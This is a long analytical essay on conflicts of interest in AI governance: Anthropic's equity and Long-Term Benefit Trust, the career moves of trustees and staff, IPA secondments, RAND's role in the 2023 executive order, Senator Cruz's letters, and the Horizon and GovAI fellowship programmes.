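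Some commenters argued that equity can make a warning more persuasive, because a shareholder who calls for a halt is arguing against their own interest. This is probably true inside the company, where colleagues hold the same shares. Outside it, many people already believe that talk of catastrophe is a sales technique, and they will not see a shareholder's warning as courageous.

The first reader seems to have been right about people who decide whether a model is safe to train or release. They make judgements under great uncertainty, often against a deadline, and even honest people can easily persuade themselves that the convenient answer is right. Paying these staff the same amount in cash would avoid Carlsmith's recruitment problem, and Anthropic could afford it. The company employed about 5,300 people and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026.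 The case is weaker for Carlsmith's job, because someone who drafts a description of good behaviour less often faces a single decision worth billions. The case could become stronger if the document began to forbid things that customers would pay for.

Many employees have chosen a partial remedy, pledging shares to charity. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' one to one on up to a quarter. A pledge removes private gain from the pledged shares. But as with Moskovitz's transfer, the donor still wants the shares to rise, possibly with a clearer conscience, because the money would go to causes they care about. Arrangements about Karnofsky's own pay would achieve little, since nearly all of his household's stake comes from his wife's position as a founder.

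### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

People inside Anthropic may have reasons to favour the company, so it built the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give outsiders the power to restrain it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's status as a public benefit corporation neither makes its directors answerable to anyone except stockholders nor aligns their incentives with the public's. The Trust lets people who own no part of the company choose most of its directors.

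The Trust elects directors through Class T stock, a special class with no economic value and almost no voting rights except the right to elect and remove certain directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a gradual start, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. According to a clause quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last step would come by 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board confirmed that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Since the listing, the Trust has elected four of the seven directors.

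The trustees do not manage the company day to day, but they receive advance notice of certain major actions. An Anthropic employee has written that the company also consults them on changes to the scaling policy, which the board must approve, and sends them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. If they thought a release reckless, they could object in private, and if the company ignored them, they could replace directors. The new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. This power is strong but slow, and using it would be very disruptive, as it was when OpenAI's board used a similar power in 2023.

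The founders elect the remaining directors and also influence nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption in the Nasdaq rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee, where most listed companies must have independent directors. The board's safety and risk committee has two outside members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former Trump White House official Chris Liddell.

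Critics doubted from early on that the Trust could withstand a determined company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The employee who described these consultations also wrote that the Trust's right to appoint a majority could not change without the Trust's own consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, so the employee may have been describing older rules.

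Employees vote on such matters through another special class of stock, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. So the staff with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most, and many of them presumably care about AI safety. They could protect the Trust if the founders turned against it, or they could side with the founders, whose fortunes depend on the company.

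### The trustees

The first five trustees, appointed in 2023, had good credentials and no shares in Anthropic. They also had links to organisations that Karnofsky had helped to found. Jason Matheny, who had served in the Biden White House, ran RAND, which received Open Philanthropy grants. Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. Kanika Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, ran programmes that GiveWell recommended to donors. Zachary Robinson went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Open Philanthropy was one of its major funders.

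| Trustee | On the Trust | Main post during that time | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Chief executive, RAND | Left because of possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Joined US AISI as head of AI safety |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Term concluded |
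| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism | Term concluded |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment, until July | Joined Anthropic as an executive |
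| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard | Still serving |

Two of the five trustees left within a year. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a statement that Matheny stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. He did not wait for a specific problem to arise, which sets a demanding standard. Christiano resigned because he was about to lead safety work at the government body that would test Anthropic's models. Both resignations were proper, but they left the Trust with three members for over a year, none of whom had done technical research on AI safety.

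The replacements have come from fields further from AI safety. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and has written about AI models that give different answers to the same research question. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he filled one of two vacant seats, so one of the five seats is still empty.

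### Cuéllar's move

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026. He had co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a California law that Anthropic endorsed as a bill. The law requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

In August 2026 Anthropic hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He gave up his seat on the Trust and now reports to Daniela Amodei, Business Standard reported. At the time, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology in a dispute over military uses, and the administration had temporarily barred the company from selling its strongest models to foreigners. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, had already joined Anthropic, but Cuéllar came directly from the body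 that was supposed to oversee the company.

Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on this than Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*. Nothing public suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. When he joined the Trust, he said he would leave Carnegie in July to run two programmes at Stanford, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, which is some evidence that he had not planned the move to Anthropic's staff. Resigning from the Trust removed any conflict of interest from then on.

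The months before his resignation are harder to assess. A trustee helps to choose the directors who supervise the company's senior managers, and Cuéllar was about to become one of those managers. If he and Anthropic began discussing the job in June, say, he was hoping for a job at the company while he was helping to oversee it. Neither the date the talks began nor whether he then recused himself is public. No cooling-off period delayed his move. A rule that barred trustees from taking a job at Anthropic for a year or two after leaving the trust would do the company little harm, and would show future trustees that good relations with its managers could not lead quickly to an executive's pay, which can be very large. In 2024 Anthropic gave its chief financial officer options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express.

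### What independence the trustees can offer

Anthropic's first answer to doubts about the Trust is that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Shah, the chair, gets a fixed annual fee that does not rise with the share price. This protection is stronger than any that applies to the company's own safety staff, but it is weaker for the board. From 2027 the outside directors, including those the trustees elect, will receive $325,000 a year in stock awards and $100,000 in cash. That is normal for a public company, but it means the trustees can act only through directors who own shares.

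The company also points to the selection process, in which existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so managers cannot simply install their friends. Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment describes the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Shah praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called that the standard for trustees, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke, ex-US Fed Chair, joins Anthropic's AI benefit trust*. It is unclear how much influence this consultation gives Anthropic. Trustees who pick their own successors can also keep the same outlook for a long time, even without pressure from the company.

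The first five trustees could have been independent of Anthropic's profits while sharing most of its founders' beliefs. They would probably have stopped the company from abandoning safety for money. They were less likely to question whether a safety-minded lab should be racing at all, since the founders, the donors and much of the trustees' own circle had accepted that it should. The Trust has largely answered this objection by adding Bernanke, Stubbs and Fontaine, none of whom built a career in effective altruism or AI safety research.

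The Trust has gained that distance but lost expertise. Mowshowitz writes that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano could have read a report on a model's capabilities and judged whether the tests were any good. A central banker will have to ask someone, and the people best able to explain the report work at Anthropic, some of them after years at Open Philanthropy. Outside trustees who depend on their advice may end up with the shared assumptions anyway.

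The February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy was the Trust's clearest chance so far to show its independence. According to published appointments, the Trust had three members that month. Shah had served since the start, Fontaine for less than a year and Cuéllar for about five weeks. If Anthropic followed the practice its employee described, it consulted the trustees before it dropped the pause pledge. They made no public objection. They may have agreed with Karnofsky that stopping alone would achieve little, or won changes in private.

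## Think-tank staff and sponsored fellows in the US government

Jason Matheny spent years moving between government and think tanks before he gave up his seat as an Anthropic trustee because of RAND's policy work. He ran a research agency for the American intelligence services, founded CSET in 2019, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became chief executive of RAND. While at the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan on loan from CSET under an IPA assignment. Since 2022, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has also paid specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in federal agencies and Congress. Critics often describe these moves as a single scheme by Open Philanthropy to place its people in Washington, although loans and fellowships follow different rules.

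### How an IPA assignment works

The Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, requires a person to have worked for their home employer in a career position for at least 90 days before an IPA assignment. The agency, the employer and the employee sign an agreement that covers duties, pay and the conflict-of-interest laws. The assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. It ends immediately if the person leaves the home employer. The agreement should guarantee them their old job, or a comparable one, when they return.

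The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever organisation benefits more should pay more. Someone who is given a set of tasks rather than an established federal post usually stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency reimburses the employer for whatever share the two have agreed. So the government may pay in full for one borrowed adviser while a university or a donor pays for another who does similar work.

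Universities qualify for the programme automatically, and government-funded research centres also qualify. Under the federal regulation (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*), a nonprofit needs a federal agency to certify that one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management.

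*Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), written when Cusick directed the Office of Government Ethics, sets out the ethics rules for staff borrowed under the act. They count as federal employees under the criminal conflict-of-interest laws. They may not represent their home employer before the government or, without a waiver, take official action that would directly and predictably affect the employer's finances. After they leave, they may never represent anyone before the government on a particular contract, grant or similar matter that they worked on personally. Those who held senior posts also face the one-year ban on lobbying their old department.

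Federal law normally forbids officials to take a private salary for public work, but borrowed staff may, because the Act lets their home employer pay them. Someone on full leave from a university may work on general policies that affect universities as a group. Agencies can waive the ban on working on matters that affect the home employer, and Cusick noted that they disagreed about when to do so. Whether borrowed staff must disclose their finances publicly depends on the post. An adviser with a set of ad hoc duties need not file the public report, though the agency may require a confidential one.

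### Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra

Matheny held posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. According to documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, he hired Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help the administration develop its AI policies. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who had written books on hacking and statecraft, so he was clearly qualified for the job.

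*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023), reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's work in the White House, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for it. The documents support the charge that a former director recruited from his own staff through a channel that required no open competition, but they weaken the more serious charge that a donor bought a presidential adviser. Managers in every field hire people they trust, but several hires from one centre may bring the same views with them.

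Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and had spent his career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, leads the world in AI. He said that Congress had passed the Act to bring "technical academics" into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the loan was improper or unusual, but it does not address how widely the White House looked for candidates.

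Tarun Chhabra had also been a senior fellow at CSET, as well as a fellow at the Brookings Institution, before he joined the National Security Council staff in January 2021 to work on technology. He stayed until the end of the administration, and in 2025 Anthropic hired him to lead its national security policy. His move raises a more direct question than Buchanan's, because Chhabra helped run a policy that his next employer later defended. If he had been negotiating with Anthropic while in office, the law would have required him to stay out of matters that directly affected its finances. Nothing public suggests that he was. His move was not typical either, since most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some went to industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*.

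### Did the chip controls serve Anthropic?

The Washington Examiner's account mentions the limits on chip sales to China, which Buchanan helped design, alongside Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and the company's 2025 letter defending the limits. The order of events makes it unlikely that the limits were meant to help Anthropic.

| Date | CSET and chip policy | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | CSET publishes Saif Khan's paper on how the United States and its allies could keep their lead in AI chips | Does not yet exist |
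| February 2020 | CSET publishes Carrick Flynn's paper, which recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment | Does not yet exist |
| Early 2021 | Matheny joins the White House | Raises its first $124 million |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Has no product on sale |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration extends limits on chip sales to much of the world | Sells Claude to businesses and the public |
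| Spring 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the January rule | Urges the government to keep strong controls |

CSET's staff were arguing for export controls over a year before Anthropic existed. Khan later joined the National Security Council staff. Researchers who had publicly argued for the controls went into government and carried them out, as readers of their papers would have expected.

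The idea of restricting China's access to chip technology did not come from CSET alone. In 2019 the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips made with American technology. By 2021 officials of both parties wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking. CSET contributed technical knowledge about which machines and chips mattered.

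By 2025 Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls, because Chinese companies were competing with it and the controls might leave more chips for American buyers. Its letter is therefore equally consistent with self-interest and conviction. But that interest cannot explain advice that CSET published in 2019. A better criticism would be that the investment made supporters of controls slower to reconsider them, for instance when opponents argued that controls were pushing China to build its own industry. Testing that would require comparing the dates with what each person wrote as the evidence changed.

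The word "rule" also causes some confusion. The Washington Examiner wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. In May 2025 the administration rescinded the January rule, which covered much of the world, but that decision did not repeal the separate 2022 controls on China.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's case fits the critics' description more closely because the evidence is about drafting. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share their safety test results.

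In the months before, Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, and then $10 million for biosecurity work. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion, Bordelon reported. CSET probably would not have survived without Open Philanthropy's money, but RAND would have, since the grants were small relative to its budget of several hundred million dollars a year. Discretionary money can still change what an institution studies, particularly when its chief executive already shares the donor's concerns. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing RAND's analysis or outcomes.

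In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised the report. According to a later letter from Senator Ted Cruz, which cites Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on Section 4. A week before the signing, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming White House action on AI. RAND's spokesman said it had given initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible if his staff did the drafting and he did not, but they leave unclear how much of the final text began at RAND.

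An AI researcher quoted by Politico, and later by Liberty Nation, said RAND had become an "influence operation" by making the first recommendations when it could have given technical help with the administration's own priorities. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because think tanks exist to make recommendations and officials regularly ask them for draft language. The real fault was that readers of the order did not know who had helped to write it.

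They also could not easily see that Matheny was then a trustee of Anthropic, one of the companies the order covered. RAND said it had reviewed his seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He had no shares, but a trustee has duties to the body he serves, and RAND did not say publicly whether he had stayed out of its work on the order. He left the Trust in December 2023, the month Politico's report appeared.

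### Who gains from a licence?

The content of RAND's advice is a better test of favouritism than its funding. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, circulated a proposal to require companies to get a government licence for advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that he wanted it and its attribution kept off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was unfinished. That may be true, but once the draft had gone to so many congressional staff, their constituents should arguably have been able to read it too.

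Matheny openly recommended licensing in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate panel on AI and other catastrophic risks. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because few companies could comply. OpenAI's chief executive had called for licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed them that June because licensing "looks like picking winners". A man who would soon be an Anthropic trustee was therefore promoting a policy that an Anthropic co-founder had publicly rejected, which counts against the idea that the network was taking instructions from Anthropic.

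Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies with the largest budgets but not smaller ones. His argument holds as long as the rules exempt smaller models. If the thresholds stay fixed while the technology gets cheaper, rules written for a handful of companies could come to cover hundreds, and Raji's concern would then be right even if nobody had intended that result.

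In any case, the executive order did not create licences. It required reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was also one of Anthropic's four directors, a tie that bore more directly on Washington than Moskovitz's shares did. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. As a director, Muehlhauser still owed it loyalty, while his main job was to support work on AI policy, some of which would shape the rules Anthropic had to follow. Levine did not say in his published answer whether Muehlhauser stayed out of grants that might affect the company.

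### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. His letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) began by questioning how agencies had done the work required by the executive order with so few new hires. The order had set them more than 100 tasks, and by April the White House said they had finished everything due within 180 days, but they had hired only about 150 people for AI work. Cruz suggested that agencies might have used borrowed staff, though he acknowledged other possibilities, such as giving existing employees extra duties.

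Cruz's best argument was about record-keeping. He cited a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to show that agencies need not report IPA assignments to OPM. Agencies keep their own copies of the agreements, and OPM can ask for reports, but there is no central public list. Anyone who wants to know which think tanks have lent staff to which offices must ask each agency. Cruz asked Commerce for every name, office, assignment and agreement, and gave it two weeks to respond.

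The evidence of harm was weaker. Cruz attributed his concern about fellows and their funders to unnamed "critics", and his source was Bordelon's article. He cited the New York Post for the claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of people at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. Moskovitz was not a large AI company, though he had invested in one AI company and had run a different software business. Cruz gave no example of a decision that an official on loan had improperly influenced. When the Washington Examiner quoted Cruz's letters in 2026 as criticism of Buchanan's loan, it was indirectly repeating some of the same press reporting.

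*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounted Politico's finding that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he became chief of staff. It had similar arrangements for others there. Schmidt also had large investments in AI companies. Cruz mentioned this case too, and it fits his complaint about private money in the White House better than Buchanan's secondment does, since the government paid for Buchanan.

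In a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, Cruz said that RAND had "an outsized role" in the executive order and that the order captured all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate. The match is significant, but because RAND also helped draft the order, it does not show whether the recommendations or the order's provisions came first, or whether officials already agreed with the recommendations. Cruz asked RAND to describe its role in detail, name every employee who had advised on the order, and list the staff whom another organisation had paid.

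The letter contains mistakes that weaken it. Cruz called Matheny a trustee of Anthropic nine months after Matheny had left that role. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although Moskovitz and Tuna financed it. Much of the rest of the letter concerned RAND's research on misinformation, which Cruz saw as part of a campaign to censor Americans. Neither RAND nor the four agencies seem to have published a reply. A reply would have been useful, because the questions about names and funders were reasonable.

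Later in 2024 Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations, particularly GovAI, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he objected that the British centre had lobbied federal officials and co-hosted an AI policy conference in San Francisco. The Justice Department is not known to have acted on his allegations.

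### The Horizon fellowship: money and selection

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first Horizon fellows. Levine said that Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, and that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave $11.8 million more in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025).

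Horizon says it has many donors from across the ideological spectrum. Outsiders can't easily check this. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists large grants for 2024 of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage accounts on behalf of donors, whose names need not appear in the filings. The stated purpose of the larger grant was "health". When Bordelon asked in 2023 what share of the budget came from Open Philanthropy, Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer.

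Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and complete short paid work tests. Successful applicants receive about ten weeks of part-time training and help finding a host, then one to two years of funding at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices.

In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", while also valuing ideological diversity and not expecting any particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship left this out. The wording is not a test of belief, but a programme can end up with like-minded people without one. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, so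 some applicants will have found it because they already cared about the subject. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board or advisory board.

Some evidence counts against the claim that Horizon's placements are a campaign run by one Democratic donor. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays that criticise predictions of AI catastrophe and oppose heavy regulation. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It had also placed people at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

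### What the fellows may work on

Both press investigations said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets Horizon pay fellows in Congress, but this seems to be a mistake. The regulation covers some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and lets OPM add similar agencies, but it does not list the offices of senators and representatives. Fellows in those offices come under the ethics rules of each chamber, which are in one way stricter than the rules for executive agencies because they take the sponsor's interests into account.

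The Senate normally forbids private support for official work, but makes an exception for fellowships that are mainly of educational benefit to the fellow. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow, and how much, at the start and end of the fellowship and every quarter in between. In the House, a fellow should not have duties that bring any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsor, apart from the fellow's own education. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may work for a committee but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

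How these rules apply to Horizon depends on what counts as an interest. Moskovitz's money made up a large part, perhaps most, of Horizon's early budget. If "interest" means financial gain, his stake in Anthropic at the time gave offices a reason to keep fellows away from bills that would help or hurt the company. If it includes the causes a donor cares about, fellows could hardly have worked on AI safety. That reading would also stop a scientific society's fellows from working on science. Neither ethics committee has published a ruling on Horizon. The financial reading is more workable, but even under it, a fellow's work on a licensing bill in 2023 was not clearly allowed.

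Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner repeated his remark two years later. POGO itself sponsors congressional fellows, and it publishes their pay and makes them agree not to work on anything that benefits POGO.

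Congress has rarely enforced its ethics rules for fellows carefully. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, and found about 14 per cent left out the source of the fellow's income. It also compared the forms with a science association's list of 230 Senate placements over a decade, and found only 42 per cent of those fellows had filed even one of the two required forms. The American Nuclear Society paid one fellow $60,000, and he worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed. POGO did not accuse the society of using him to manipulate the law, but thought the case appeared to break the Senate's rules.

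These figures predate Horizon, so they don't measure its compliance, but they show that AI did not create the problem. A sponsor need not disclose its funders, so a fellow could file an accurate form that named Horizon and not Good Ventures. The House required no public report.

### How much influence did the investigations find?

Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators who worked with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. The fellow in Young's office specialised in biosecurity. At least two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press and public. The website of Open Philanthropy, the fellows' sponsor, had said that they would help with "drafting legislation".

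The offices said that their elected members made the decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's spokesperson said that the fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research. The offices have an incentive to give such answers, but the answers are specific enough that a colleague could contradict them.

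The most awkward case was in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, where a Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI while Blumenthal was working on a licensing plan of the kind OpenAI's chief executive favoured. The senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan. Bordelon did not report whether the fellow still had OpenAI equity, which would have been a serious conflict of interest, more so than anything about Horizon's donors.

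The Washington Examiner's 2025 article focused on chips. Horizon's published profiles said that one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had supported export controls and that another, at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had researched them. Both then received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's business with China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

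Banks was already a hawk on China, and the bill would have appealed to him without a fellow's advice. An office that wants tighter controls is likely to choose a fellow who knows about them. Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization", which would produce the same pattern. It would be evidence of influence if an office changed its position after a fellow arrived and similar offices without fellows did not. Neither investigation looked for this, and the comparison would be hard to make with about 15 congressional placements.

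The researchers who criticised the network in 2023 cared less about individual bills. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's proposed AI bill of rights, feared that fellows and think tanks would focus Congress's limited attention on distant catastrophes, and that lawmakers would neglect discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. RAND answered that analysts can discuss both at once. That is true of RAND, which has hundreds of researchers, but less true of a senator's office with one person who understands AI. This kind of influence is plausible, and it would not require anyone to break a rule or profit from a share price. The investigations offer less evidence of it than their headlines suggest, because they listed where fellows worked but did not study how Congress spent its time.

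The Horizon Institute for Public Service makes its strongest claim to lasting influence in its own recruitment material. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to full-time posts in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished by then had done so. Neither figure shows how many would have gone into government anyway, though the fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision.

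That success is in some tension with the rules for IPA assignments. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, and says the IPA programme is not a way to change careers. The 90-day requirement and the guaranteed return also suit people with settled jobs elsewhere, while Horizon recruits people to start them on government careers. Whether a particular agency placement breaks the guidance depends on whether the Act covered the fellow and on the placement's agreement, which is seldom public.

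Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. House offices lost more than 3,000 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to figures that POGO cited. Many of those offices would probably have had no AI specialist without an outside sponsor. POGO proposed keeping the fellowships, putting the disclosure forms online and extending the Senate's reporting rules to the House. For Horizon, the forms would also need to name the donors behind the sponsor.

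## GovAI alumni in companies, governments and funders

GovAI, like Horizon, trains newcomers to become specialists in AI policy, but does so in its own offices. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and then look for jobs. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and took about 80 fellows. GovAI lists alumni at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at UK AISI and the EU AI Office, in the US Senate and the Commerce Department, and at RAND, CSET and the Heritage Foundation. Several of its founders and senior staff have made similar moves.

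### A founder's move to DeepMind

GovAI dates its founding to 2016, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe ran it at Yale. It became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and an independent nonprofit in 2021, with Ben Garfinkel as director.

GovAI left Oxford when it did because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his post there. GovAI's other stated reasons for leaving were that a nonprofit would have less administration and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

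At first GovAI expected Dafoe to stay on as co-leader. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, helped to run it. GovAI's staff answered that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves, for instance if GovAI published a ranking of how responsible the labs were. Recusal would resolve the conflict over a ranking, but it would do less about conflicts in choosing what to study, since a study of almost any rule for AI companies could affect Alphabet.

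Dafoe's formal role then shrank to president, an advisory post, and later to chair of the advisory board. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as an affiliate and as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind. The reader's objection is therefore much weaker now, though three other affiliates also work at Google DeepMind.

### The rule on company money

GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy while Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, was still its legal sponsor. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the related decision, and those with a strong conflict must not offer an opinion on it either. GovAI also wrote that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". The funders it named for 2025 are consistent with this: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing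 Fund, Longview Philanthropy and donors on two giving websites.

The rule does not cover a donor's own investments. GovAI said in the same policy that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor held shares in Anthropic until 2025. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records a grant of $441,613, and its *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another of $2.8 million. Together the two grants equal a little over a quarter of the $11.9 million GovAI spent in 2025, though they may have been meant to last longer than a year.

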